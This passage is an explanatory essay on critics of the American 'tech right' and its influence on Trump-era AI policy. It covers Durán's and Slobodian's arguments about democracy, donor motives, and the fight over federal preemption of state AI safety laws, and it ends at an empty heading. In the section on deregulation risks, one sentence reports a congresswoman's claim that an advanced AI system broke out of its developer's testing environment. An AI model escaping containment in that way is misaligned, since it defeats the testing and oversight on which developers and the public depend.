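# Critics of the tech right: the case made by journalists, scholars, AI safety advocates and Democrats

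## Who the tech right are and who criticises them

The tech right is a network of American technology investors, company founders and government officials who aligned themselves with Donald Trump and who want artificial intelligence (AI) to develop quickly and under few rules. It has no membership list and no agreed programme beyond that preference, but its members have held senior posts in Trump's second administration, advised the president and funded election campaigns. Federal AI policy since January 2025 has largely followed their views. Journalists, scholars, AI safety researchers and Democratic politicians have all attacked that influence, for reasons that only partly overlap. Their complaints have mattered more in practice since November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The new majorities take control on 3 January 2027.

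### The members

Six people recur in accounts of the network. Peter Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and supported Trump as early as 2016. Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young technology companies. David Sacks, another venture capitalist, co-hosts the podcast *All-In* and was Trump's first AI and crypto "czar", an informal title for a White House adviser who coordinates policy on a subject. JD Vance, the vice president, worked for one of Thiel's investment firms before he entered politics.

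The boundary of the group is harder to draw. Heads of large companies, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, gathered at the White House five weeks before the 2026 midterm elections to sign on to Trump's "Super Intelligence" agenda, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Such executives deal with whichever party governs, so their attendance is weak evidence of shared belief. Political donations are somewhat better evidence. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a survey of the groups that compete over AI policy, lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, to a network of campaign groups called Leading the Future.

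Even the core members disagree. Musk fell out with Trump in 2025, after the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office Musk had championed, failed to deliver its savings, though according to Chronicles' *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* (2025) they later seemed to make amends. In June 2026 Sacks opposed federal ownership of shares in AI companies while Trump was hinting that he liked the idea (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Jason Calacanis, who moderates *All-In*, often criticises Trump over Iran and inflation. Export policy also divides the network from some of its natural allies. Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, want American firms to sell advanced AI chips to China, but The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* reports that two think tanks friendly to AI, the American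 Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, oppose those sales. The same article judges the technology enthusiasts to be the smallest of three camps on the American right and attributes their influence to energy, money and access to the top of government.

### How the coalition formed

The tech right's ideas predate its alliance with Trump. In October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* summarises it as blaming regulation for holding back human ingenuity and calling for faster development of new technology, above all AI. In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump, saying they would support any candidate who backed their agenda for "Little Tech", a16z's term for startups. Musk and other investors also joined the campaign that year, and Trump chose Vance as his running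 mate.

Writers disagree about why they moved. A common explanation, which the magazine The Argument describes but questions, is that Democrats drove them away by expanding antitrust enforcement under Joe Biden and by alienating an industry whose culture is "socially liberal yet temperamentally libertarian". On this view, the investors wanted deregulation and backed the candidate who offered it. *A New Fusionism*, published in the religious conservative magazine First Things, traces the move to something deeper, a hostility to the liberal establishment that Musk and his friends shared with Trump's voters. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) argues that the investors wanted access and power all along, and that they stayed loyal even when Trump's government began to restrict AI. That loyalty does not settle the question, since investors who cared only about policy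 might also have stayed because they had no one better to lobby.

At the inauguration in January 2025, Musk, Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Sundar Pichai of Google stood in a line behind the president. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* compares them to once-hostile chieftains paying homage to Caesar. Those who had joined Trump's side earlier received posts, with Vance becoming vice president, Musk taking charge of DOGE and Sacks becoming AI czar.

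Sacks gave up that post in March 2026 but kept much of his influence. He now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, where Andreessen, Zuckerberg and David Friedberg, another *All-In* host, also sit. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes him as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to Trump. But the network does not always get the appointments it wants. In September 2026 a third *All-In* host, Chamath Palihapitiya, was among those discussed for a new czar post, but in October Trump gave it to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

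### The case for light regulation

A member of the tech right would argue that new technology makes people richer and healthier, that rules slow it down, and that nobody can yet say which rules AI needs. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Vance's warning at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Sacks argues that a federal AI agency, which he calls "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers, would leave new models waiting in long queues for approval. He does say, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, that government should act if a real problem appears, and he describes Anthropic's AI model Mythos as being on the level of a cyber weapon. But he compares the wider alarm to a moral panic and sees little evidence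 behind it.

Another part of the case is that a company selling software nationally may have to obey the laws of all fifty states. Large firms can assign lawyers and engineers to the task, but a16z points out that a startup may have no full-time lawyer, and every engineer who adapts a product to a new state law is taken away from work on the product itself. The firm's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, made the same complaint about a "state-by-state patchwork" to Marketplace (2025). At Davos in January 2026, Sacks worried about what would happen "if we have 1,200 different AI laws in the states".

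The tech right's proposed remedy is preemption, a federal measure that overrides state laws on a subject or bars states from enforcing them. If Congress preempted state rules on AI safety, for example, California could no longer enforce the law on advanced AI models that it passed in 2025. Preemption need not mean deregulation, because Congress could replace the state laws with a strict national rule. Much of the dispute is therefore about what, if anything, would replace them.

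Competition with China is another concern. Perault called the release of DeepSeek, a capable Chinese model, a "Sputnik moment", and Sacks holds that American restrictions would handicap the United States because China will not adopt the same ones. He also worries about morale. Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, reports that Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI more beneficial than harmful. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, notes that China already has stricter laws than the United States on data labelling and on marking AI-generated content, which weakens Sacks's claim about Chinese restrictions. But those laws do not limit how powerful a model may be, which is the kind of restriction Sacks chiefly fears.

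Members of the network also accuse people who ask for regulation of regulatory capture, the bending of public rules to serve the firms those rules should govern. A large AI company could do this by persuading Congress to require safety tests that no startup could afford. Sacks levels this accusation at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long called for rules on advanced AI. Sacks also says Amodei thinks such AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". Amodei replies that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies whose revenue or spending on training is below a certain level, or apply only to the most advanced models. If the exemptions work as he describes, his reply answers the complaint about startups, but not the broader objection that regulation concentrates decisions in Washington.

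### The critics

Journalists have mostly written about power and motive. Gil Durán uses "tech fascism" to mean the use of technology and private wealth to replace democratic rule with corporate rule. Others criticise policy. Platformer, a technology newsletter, accused the administration of "dangerous negligence" for waiting to see what happened with AI. Its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a possible conflict of interest, but the officials' own interest in reviewing new models in May 2026 lends the criticism some support.

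Scholars tend to ask what kind of political order the network is building. The historian Quinn Slobodian and the writer Ben Tarnoff call it "Muskism", an order in which states and citizens depend on infrastructure that founder-led firms own. Their concern would remain even if every AI model were safe, because a government that cannot do without a company's satellites or software has less power to refuse the company's owner.

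AI safety researchers and the advocates who work with them think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and they want binding rules on the companies that build the most capable models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, often says that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn concedes that California's law has made this less true, but thinks it still holds at the federal level. The safety camp has substantial funding, some of it from the AI industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation. By Gage's count, the safety and populist campaign groups together spent $44.4 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $27.9 million from the tech right.

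Democratic politicians object above all to concentrated wealth and to AI's possible effects on their voters' jobs, electricity and privacy. In their midterm victory speeches, candidates singled out AI, data centres, Musk and the large technology companies. By August, Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had begun planning for a Democratic House and hoped to work with libertarian Republicans on surveillance, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). Some campaign groups on this side object to who controls AI, not to the technology itself. The party is divided. Leading the Future has an arm that supports Democrats, and one of the groups hostile to industry money helped to defeat a sitting Democrat, Jimmy Gomez, in California.

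These critics disagree most sharply about extreme risk. Some scholars regard talk of extinction as hype that makes the companies' products sound almost omnipotent and distracts from biased software, lost jobs and surveillance. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* shares some of this suspicion and asks why anyone should listen to wealthy futurists who neglect climate change while planning colonies on Mars. Safety researchers think that extreme risk is the main danger, and that the wealth of some people who say so doesn't affect whether it is true. One defender of the movement made that point to Fortune (2025) but conceded that most people worry instead about cheating, bias and job loss.

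Critics of the tech right sometimes agree with it in part. Some scholars share Sacks's view that fear of extinction is overblown, but want more regulation for other reasons. Safety researchers agree with Andreessen that AI will transform the world, but want to slow its development, whereas he wants to speed it up. Critics' concerns also differ, so compulsory testing of the largest models might satisfy one group but do nothing for a warehouse worker whose employer uses software to watch her.

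Religious and populist conservatives also object to the tech right. One of them, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, warns of "technofeudalism". He also wants to cut off all chip sales to China, according to *MAGA figures hope Jensen Huang's spy scandal finally breaks Trump's embrace* (Curi, 2026).

These objections amount to three independent charges. Durán and Slobodian make different arguments that the tech right is hostile to democracy. Safety researchers say that its deregulation of AI is dangerous, whatever its members intend. Democrats and ethics watchdogs say that it serves its own financial interests, because investors such as Sacks have helped to set policy for an industry in which they hold stakes.

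## Is the tech right hostile to democracy? Gil Durán and Quinn Slobodian

Durán and Slobodian think the tech right endangers democracy, but they disagree about how. Durán worries about what a few very rich men believe. He says they regard democracy as an obstacle and have used their money to get around it. Slobodian and his co-author Tarnoff worry less about belief than about governments' dependence on companies like Musk's.

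### Durán's argument

Durán was a newspaper reporter before spending 15 years in California politics working for Democrats, including Dianne Feinstein, Jerry Brown and Kamala Harris. He returned to journalism in 2018 and published his book *The Nerd Reich* in August 2026. His history with Democrats is a reason to check his work, and much of it is easy to check because he relies mainly on his subjects' public essays, speeches and podcasts. He told Fresh Air in *'The Nerd Reich' tracks the 'unmasking of Silicon Valley's true politics'* that none of the book came from secret documents. However, public statements reveal little about how officials reached their decisions.

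His argument has four premises:

1. Leading figures in the tech right have rejected democracy in public.
2. Their money and patronage carried these ideas into government.
3. Federal policy now follows the ideas.
4. "Fascism" is the right word for the result.

### What Thiel, Yarvin and Srinivasan have said

In *The Education of a Libertarian* (Cato Unbound, 2009), Thiel wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He reasoned that voters do not want free markets. He thought that the growth in the number of welfare recipients since 1920, together with votes for women, had made "capitalist democracy" a contradiction, because both groups tended to resist libertarian policies. He suggested that libertarians use technology to escape politics, on the internet, in outer space or in settlements at sea, rather than overthrow anything. When readers objected to the remark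 about women, he replied that no class of people should lose the vote, though he had little hope that voting would make things better. The essay is good evidence that Thiel had given up on democracy, but much weaker evidence that he wanted to take it away from others.

Durán traces Thiel's outlook to *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by the investment writers James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg. They predicted that digital money and automation would undermine nation states, and that a wealthy "cognitive elite" would profit from the collapse. Durán says Thiel has named the book as one of his reasons for starting PayPal.

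Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who began blogging in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug, goes much further than Thiel and wants to replace American democracy with a dictatorship. Jamison and Dwoskin, in *Curtis Yarvin helped inspire DOGE. Now he scorns it*, quote his proposal for thousands of small countries, each governed by a corporation "without regard to the residents' opinions".

Srinivasan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, proposes the "network state", an online community that raises money, acquires territory and founds its own country. Durán made his name with a 2024 article about him in The New Republic, *The Tech Baron Seeking to Purge San Francisco of “Blues”*. It describes a four-hour podcast from 2023 in which Srinivasan imagined a San Francisco where tech industry loyalists, the "Grays", would wear grey T-shirts and carry identity cards that admitted them to districts under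 their control. They would win over the police with banquets and jobs for officers' relatives. Republicans, or "Reds", would be welcome in these districts, but Srinivasan said to "push out all Blues", meaning liberal voters.

A city that shuts people out of whole districts because of how they vote is not democratic, and Srinivasan returned to excluding Blues several times. Other parts of his proposal sound playful, such as a "Gray Pride" parade featuring an "A.I. Flying Spaghetti Monster". Durán's argument is weaker when he treats jokes as sincere. Yarvin once wondered whether a corporate government of San Francisco might turn unproductive residents into fuel for buses, then wrote that he was kidding. Durán told Fresh Air that such jokes are true messages disguised as satire. Some may be, but a reader who assumes they all are cannot tell when a writer was only joking.

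The three men also want different things. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the industry, points out that Yarvin wants to change how the United States is governed, whereas Srinivasan wants to leave it and has moved to Singapore. They also don't speak for everyone in the network. Andreessen has called Yarvin a friend, and he wrote a blurb for Srinivasan's book praising the rate at which Srinivasan produces good ideas. That shows sympathy, but it doesn't establish that Andreessen wants to end elections.

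None of the three has given Durán an interview, and their replies have had little substance. Durán says that after the article on Srinivasan, people threatened to sue him and claimed he had made the story up, although he had linked to the recordings. Yarvin sent him many long emails. In one, which Durán published in The Nerd Reich's *Some Praise From Curtis Yarvin*, Yarvin credited him with a "(relatively) open Machiavellianism" but did not address the charge of fascism. Durán turned down an invitation to appear on stage with Yarvin because he did not want to legitimise him. Thiel's 2009 clarification is still the most direct answer from any of them, and it covers only the right to vote.

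### How the ideas reached Washington

Durán's best evidence for patronage is Vance's career. Vance met Thiel at Yale Law School in 2011 and later worked for him. When Vance set up his own fund, Thiel and Andreessen invested in it. Thiel then spent $15 million on Vance's Senate campaign, which Durán says was more than any individual had ever spent to elect a senator. He also says Thiel made peace between Vance and Trump, whom Vance had once called "America's Hitler".

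Vance picked up some of Yarvin's ideas before he became vice president, and Durán can point to Vance's own words as evidence. On a podcast in 2021, Vance cited Yarvin by name and then said that Trump, if he returned to office, should fire every mid-level bureaucrat and "replace them with our people". He added that Trump should defy the courts if they objected.

It is less clear how much control Thiel's money bought. A reviewer for the magazine Compact finds it implausible that Thiel is "the real power behind the throne", as Durán calls him, since he stayed out of the 2024 campaign and has spent much of Trump's second term giving lectures on theology. This is a good objection to the claim that Thiel runs the government. It is a weaker objection to Durán's account of Vance, because Thiel had helped put Vance in the Senate before the 2024 campaign. But patronage does not always work. Blake Masters,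 another former employee of Thiel's who cited Yarvin, ran for the Senate in Arizona when Vance ran in Ohio, and lost.

### From RAGE to DOGE

Durán links DOGE to these ideas more often than any other policy. In 2012 Yarvin called for a new leader to "Retire All Government Employees", or RAGE, and replace them with loyalists. In The Nerd Reich's *'Reboot' Revealed*, Durán writes that DOGE "is just a rebranded version of RAGE".

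Yarvin had the idea before Musk went to Washington, but that does not show that Yarvin caused DOGE. American conservatives were promising to shrink the civil service long before he started blogging. Durán would need to show that the people who ran DOGE had read Yarvin and, harder to prove, that they would have acted differently if they hadn't.

There is decent evidence that they had read Yarvin. In May 2025 two advisers to DOGE told the Washington Post reporters Jamison and Dwoskin that he was a powerful influence on the people carrying out its work. One called it "an open secret that everyone in policymaking roles has read Yarvin". At least one spoke anonymously, so readers can't judge how much that adviser knew. It is harder to establish whether Yarvin shaped DOGE itself. The historian Joshua Tait, who has written about Yarvin, told the reporters that DOGE would probably have existed without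 him, but that he had spent years building a justification for it. The political philosopher Danielle Allen saw "no question" that his work offered a blueprint. Both could be right, since DOGE could have followed his blueprint even if it would have been created anyway.

The two plans also differ in purpose. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings* notes that Yarvin wanted to retire civil servants to change the regime, and was willing to keep them on full pay. Musk promised to save $2 trillion. Yarvin compared DOGE to chimpanzees performing Wagner, and said that he had never met Musk and did not see him "thinking like me". Allen doubts that Yarvin is a reliable witness to his own views, and Yarvin had an obvious reason to distance himself from a failing project. Even Musk later called DOGE only "somewhat successful" (Barrow 2025, *Elon Musk admits DOGE was only ‘somewhat successful’*).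 On this evidence, Yarvin probably influenced how DOGE's staff understood their work, but the cuts probably didn't depend on him.

Durán also notes that Yarvin had urged the United States to cut foreign aid before Trump's government dismantled USAID, the agency that distributed it. In 2023 Trump proposed ten new "Freedom Cities" on federal land. Durán regards these as network states, though he admits that little has come of them.

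However, the main prediction of *The Sovereign Individual*, that nation states would weaken and break up, has not come true. Compact's reviewer points out that Thiel, in a 2020 preface, called the rise of China the biggest development since the book appeared. Thiel also wrote that AI is "communist" because it helps large states control an economy from the centre. American technology companies now seek alliances with the national security agencies, and even cryptocurrency, which libertarians valued as a way around governments, has become entangled with the federal government. A government following a blueprint for the end of states seems unlikely to arrive at these policies.

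Durán told Fresh Air that the industry's alliance with Trump could count as an attempt at a network state, because it uses money and influence to take over an existing government. But if leaving a government and joining one both fit his theory, almost nothing the tech right does could count against it.

### Is "fascism" the right word?

Durán bases the term partly on its origin in the Italian word *fascio*, which means "bundle". Mussolini wanted to bundle every institution in Italy under the authority of the state, and Durán says tech fascists bundle powerful technologies for authoritarian ends. Compact's reviewer calls this a red herring, since other kinds of regime also try to bring things together under one authority.

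The reviewer is right about the etymology, but Durán's case doesn't depend on it. Srinivasan's Grays have uniforms, a loyal police force and a plan to expel political opponents, all of which recall fascist movements. The comparison fits Thiel's 2009 essay less well, because Thiel wanted to escape the state, while Mussolini wanted everyone inside it. "Authoritarian" would describe Yarvin just as well and cause less dispute about parallels with the 1930s. A reader can reject the label and still accept most of Durán's facts, since his evidence about patronage doesn't rely on it.

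### Muskism

Slobodian and Tarnoff start from how Musk's companies work. The title of their 2026 book, *Muskism*, alludes to Fordism, a term economists and sociologists use for the mid-twentieth-century economic order. Factories like Henry Ford's mass-produced cars and other goods, and workers earned enough to buy them. Unions and the welfare state helped sustain this arrangement. In *Muskism as Fordism*, Slobodian and Tarnoff ask how Musk's kind of business makes money and what everyone else gets that persuades them to accept it. Earlier scholars asked the same questions about Ford.

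Their answer about money is "state symbiosis", in which a company uses contracts, loans or subsidies from the state to build something the state then finds hard to do without. They say Musk sells "sovereignty-as-a-service", meaning that governments rent from him the ability to carry out basic functions such as defence.

Everyone else gets rather little. Small investors can buy Tesla shares, and devoted followers can earn attention and some income on X, Musk's social network. Slobodian and Tarnoff call this a "fan contract" and doubt that it could hold a country together. Durán takes DOGE as proof of the tech right's power, but they see it as a sign of the limits of that power, a trial run that failed once it threatened Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programmes for older Americans.

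Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is their clearest example of symbiosis. SpaceX began in 2002 by offering the Pentagon a cheaper way to launch satellites. Government contracts helped it grow, and cheap launches later let it put up its own satellites. In *Contemplating 'Muskism' and the Age of Trillionaires* (Hendrix 2026), Tarnoff said Starlink had about 11,000 satellites, roughly 70% of all those in space. In Ukraine, both armies came to rely on satellite internet to guide their drones. Colin Kahl, then a senior Pentagon official, had to appeal to Musk personally to let Ukraine use the service. Musk reportedly cut access in southern Ukraine in 2022, which blocked a counteroffensive. Tarnoff says only that such restrictions may have altered the course of the war.

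All arms suppliers have some leverage over their customers, but a company that sells artillery shells can't switch them off after delivery. Musk could intervene during the fighting, and neither Ukrainian nor American voters could remove him. This is a problem for democracy even if his reasons were good and Yarvin had no influence on him.

It is also quite different from the escape from the state that Slobodian described in an earlier book, *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023). Próspera, a settlement in Honduras whose backers include Thiel, Andreessen and Srinivasan, is an attempt at that kind of escape. Its founders want a territory where the usual laws do not apply, but the Honduran Supreme Court declared the project unconstitutional. A determined government can close an enclave, but it will find it much harder to get rid of the company that provides its army's communications.

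Reviewers have attacked *Muskism* from opposite sides. On the left, Jacobin's *Elon Musk Represents the Right’s New Reactionary Modernism* faults the book for dwelling on ideology and neglecting wider economic forces. On the right, City Journal, which the free-market Manhattan Institute publishes, complains that the book reduces Musk to such forces. Its reviewer accepts that Tesla needed the state. Tesla received a $465 million federal loan, and its sales of regulatory credits, which other carmakers buy to meet emissions rules, equalled 43% of its net income in the first three quarters of 2024. But the reviewer argues that rival firms could apply for the same loans and bid for the same contracts, so public money alone cannot explain why Musk won. That is a fair point about his success, but governments' dependence on his companies is no less worrying, because if rivals with the same help can't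 match SpaceX, governments have no comparable alternative.

The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a more damaging criticism in Programmable Mutter's *What would Muskism be without Musk?*. He thinks Musk's position is fragile. Factories and launch sites can't move, so a hostile government could nationalise them, and Musk has to keep several governments happy because he has plants in Texas, Shanghai and Berlin. Other countries are already trying to build alternatives to Starlink. Slobodian concedes some of this. He told Hendrix that Musk might defy a federal judge in Oakland but probably not the White House. Ukraine depended on SpaceX and could not have seized it, but the United States could, so the authors' best example may be better evidence about small countries at war than about American democracy.

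### Belief or money?

Jacob Silverman's explanation in his book *Gilded Rage* is financial, and doesn't depend on Durán's account of ideology or Slobodian's of infrastructure. According to Compact's reviewer, Silverman argues that near-zero interest rates drew so much cash into venture capital in the 2010s that investors grew rich even from companies with no workable business. When inflation surged during the pandemic era, the cheap money ended and the industry needed government favours to replace it. Silverman writes that Trump would give the industry's leaders almost anything they wanted "for a fee".

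This explains the timing of the move towards Trump in 2024 well, but it does not explain Thiel, who published his essay in 2009 and supported Trump in 2016, when interest rates were still low. Higher rates affected the whole industry, and most of it did not move towards Trump. According to Wall Street Journal figures in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley’s Swing to the Right* (2025), Democrats received about 80% of the donations from the communications and electronics sector in the last election cycle.

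Reilly Steel has better data on the people in charge. He used political donations to estimate the views of 97,469 directors and executives at 9,005 American companies. Across all industries, the share who were conservative fell from about half in 2001 to 35% in 2022, and technology was among the industries that moved considerably to the left. By 2024, the overall shift had levelled off but not reversed. These figures count every person equally, and when Steel counted dollars instead, he found that the average dollar still went to the right. His dollar figures cover all industries, so they can't isolate technology, but they are consistent with a few very rich donors moving to the right while most of their colleagues did not. Musk alone spent more than $275 million to help elect Trump.

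Surveys can provide better evidence of motive. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed nearly 700 technology entrepreneurs and compared them with political donors and other wealthy Americans. The entrepreneurs were liberal on redistribution, trade and social issues, but resembled Republican donors on regulation. Computer science students at Stanford already held many of the same views, while biology students did not. Since the students had no companies to protect, this suggests that dislike of regulation is partly a matter of belief. But disliking regulation is very different from disliking democracy, and most of these entrepreneurs supported Democrats.

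To separate ideology from self-interest, researchers would have to question the same executives over many years, ask them about elections and courts as well as taxes, and compare their answers with their donations and investments. If ideology drove the move to Trump, executives who doubted democracy before interest rates rose should have backed him whether or not their firms were in trouble, and should stick with him when his policies cost them money. If self-interest drove it, the executives who moved should be those with the most to lose from higher rates or Biden's regulators, and they should leave when another party offers policies that are better for their businesses.

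For now, the best clue to donors' motives is when they gave. Straight Arrow News' *Silicon Valley leans historically left* reports that Trump's early backers in the industry were new donors such as Musk, and that the heads of the biggest companies began to give only once it was clear Trump would win. The latecomers seem to have been protecting their businesses. Musk's motives are harder to judge because he had both strong opinions and a great deal to gain.

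## Is deregulating AI dangerous? Safety researchers on preemption

While Durán and Slobodian worry about who holds power, safety researchers worry about what AI could do no matter who controls it. Their criticism would therefore apply even if everyone on the tech right supported democracy. They argue that advanced AI could cause severe harm, that companies competing to build it will not police themselves well enough, and that no federal law makes them do so. State laws are therefore the main binding rules on catastrophic risk, and if the federal government removes them before writing its own, that risk will be largely unregulated.

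### The argument for keeping state laws

Lawmakers roughly agree on which AI risks count as severe. California's law and the federal bills that borrow from it define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

The best evidence that AI could do this comes from hacking. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and Amodei wrote in June that such models could disrupt banks, infrastructure and national security. He expected biological risks to follow soon and thought "serious AI autonomy risks may not be far behind". A chief executive has an interest in making his product sound powerful, but federal officials without that interest came to share his concern about hacking. In July the Republican congresswoman Erin Houchin said that one of the country's most advanced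 systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. Concern about biological and autonomy risks is still based more on prediction than on actual harm.

California requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, reports in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that xAI, the company of tech-right founder Elon Musk, complies with a "barebones framework" that describes its practices in general terms, although Musk often warns that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. If a founder who believes in the danger publishes so little when the law requires a plan, he would probably not publish more if left to police himself.

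California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating the most advanced AI models. All three require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires outside audits. Bullock admires these laws but thinks they are too weak, partly because Illinois lets companies choose and pay their own auditors, who he expects will compete to be lenient. In his view, repealing the laws today would therefore remove only modest protections. He worries more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when he expects the models to be more dangerous and the risks harder to deny.

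### From the moratorium to the litigation task force

In spring 2025 congressional Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into Trump's budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", with a few exemptions, such as one for laws that made AI easier to adopt. The moratorium covered far more than laws on catastrophic risk. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* collects objections from groups that feared losing state rules on pornographic deepfakes, algorithms that set rents and discrimination in government programmes. None of the three state laws on advanced models was yet in force. If the moratorium had passed, no state could have enforced one until the mid-2030s.

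Opposition to the ban on state AI laws crossed party lines. MacKenzie reports in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* that 130 Republican state legislators, 129 Democrats and one independent signed a letter against it, a month after 40 state attorneys general sent their own. Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" because it would prevent states from acting without creating a national policy. Republicans offered to shorten it to five years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the ban's chief advocate in the Senate, joined the majority once he had lost.

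Supporters tried again that autumn through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Opponents described the new provision as another ban on state AI laws. More than 290 state lawmakers objected, as did a group of whistleblowers that included the former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton. The whistleblowers argued that state laws protect people who report dangers inside AI companies, and that Congress should not offer federal whistleblower protections in exchange for overriding those laws, according to MacKenzie's *Whistleblower Community Calls on Congress to Reject AI Law Preemption*. A poll by the Institute for Family Studies, which had itself campaigned against the moratorium, found that Americans opposed the provision by three to one. Congress passed the defence bill without the provision.

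Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order in December 2025 that told the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, for instance by arguing that the laws interfere with interstate commerce. The order itself blocked no state law, because a president cannot repeal one and the task force has to persuade a judge. Illinois legislators passed their law, with the audit requirement, in 2026 despite the threat of a lawsuit.

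### The White House changes its mind about testing

For months the administration dismissed the idea that advanced AI threatened national security, but Mythos changed that. According to Bullock, senior officials began to talk about balancing innovation with safety and considered requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model, much as drug companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

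In May 2026 Trump declined to sign an order on federal testing after technology executives lobbied against it. Around the start of June he signed one that set up a voluntary framework, under which developers can give the government a model to test before its release. A company that expects a bad result can choose not to take part. The National Security Agency leads the tests, which look for the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

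Within two weeks the government went much further. On 12 June it used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether.

A defender of light regulation could point out that the government acted within days and without a new law, which fits Sacks's view that it should act when a real problem appears. Bullock replies that officials were caught by surprise and improvised with powers Congress never designed for AI, and that Anthropic had no due process. He takes no firm view on whether the decision was right. The episode does weaken the claim that fewer rules give companies more certainty, since with a published standard Anthropic would at least have known in advance what it had to fix.

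### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have replaced some state AI rules with federal ones. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have enforced laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud, and laws on how people use AI after its release.

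Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives Trahan's list of the laws affected. They include a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, part of another on marking AI-generated content, and the three state laws on advanced models, which her office said the bill would "federalize". Bullock thinks the list is too short. The draft defined development to include training a model, adjusting it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release, and courts tend to judge a law by its effect rather than its label. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law already governed. Similarly, a state law on chatbots for children might be preempted if companies could obey it only by retraining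 the model. Bullock is nearly certain that the draft would also have overridden a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

In return, states would have got federal rules requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and undergo an audit every six months by a federally licensed auditor. A company that broke the safety rules could have faced fines of $1 million a day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the proposal was far narrower than the moratorium, which offered no federal standard. Bullock calls it the best federal framework yet proposed, but "net-negative as written", because three years of broad preemption would block the stronger state laws he expects.

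Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal rules a maximum for state laws instead of a minimum. State legislators told Congress that technology companies would use the preemption clause to go to court against laws it was never meant to cover, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, generally supported the effort but disliked the "aggressive auditing regime". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

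Obernolte and Trahan revised the parts on advanced models and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would override state laws on catastrophic risk from advanced models but expressly preserves others, including those on child safety. Capitol Releases reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, still objected that preemption would begin immediately, while the auditing system "will take years to set up". The new bill would block fewer state laws than the draft, but permanently, because it dropped the three-year limit.

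The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no vote on it. Federal AI legislation had largely stalled by 30 November, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new members take over on 3 January.

### What opponents would accept

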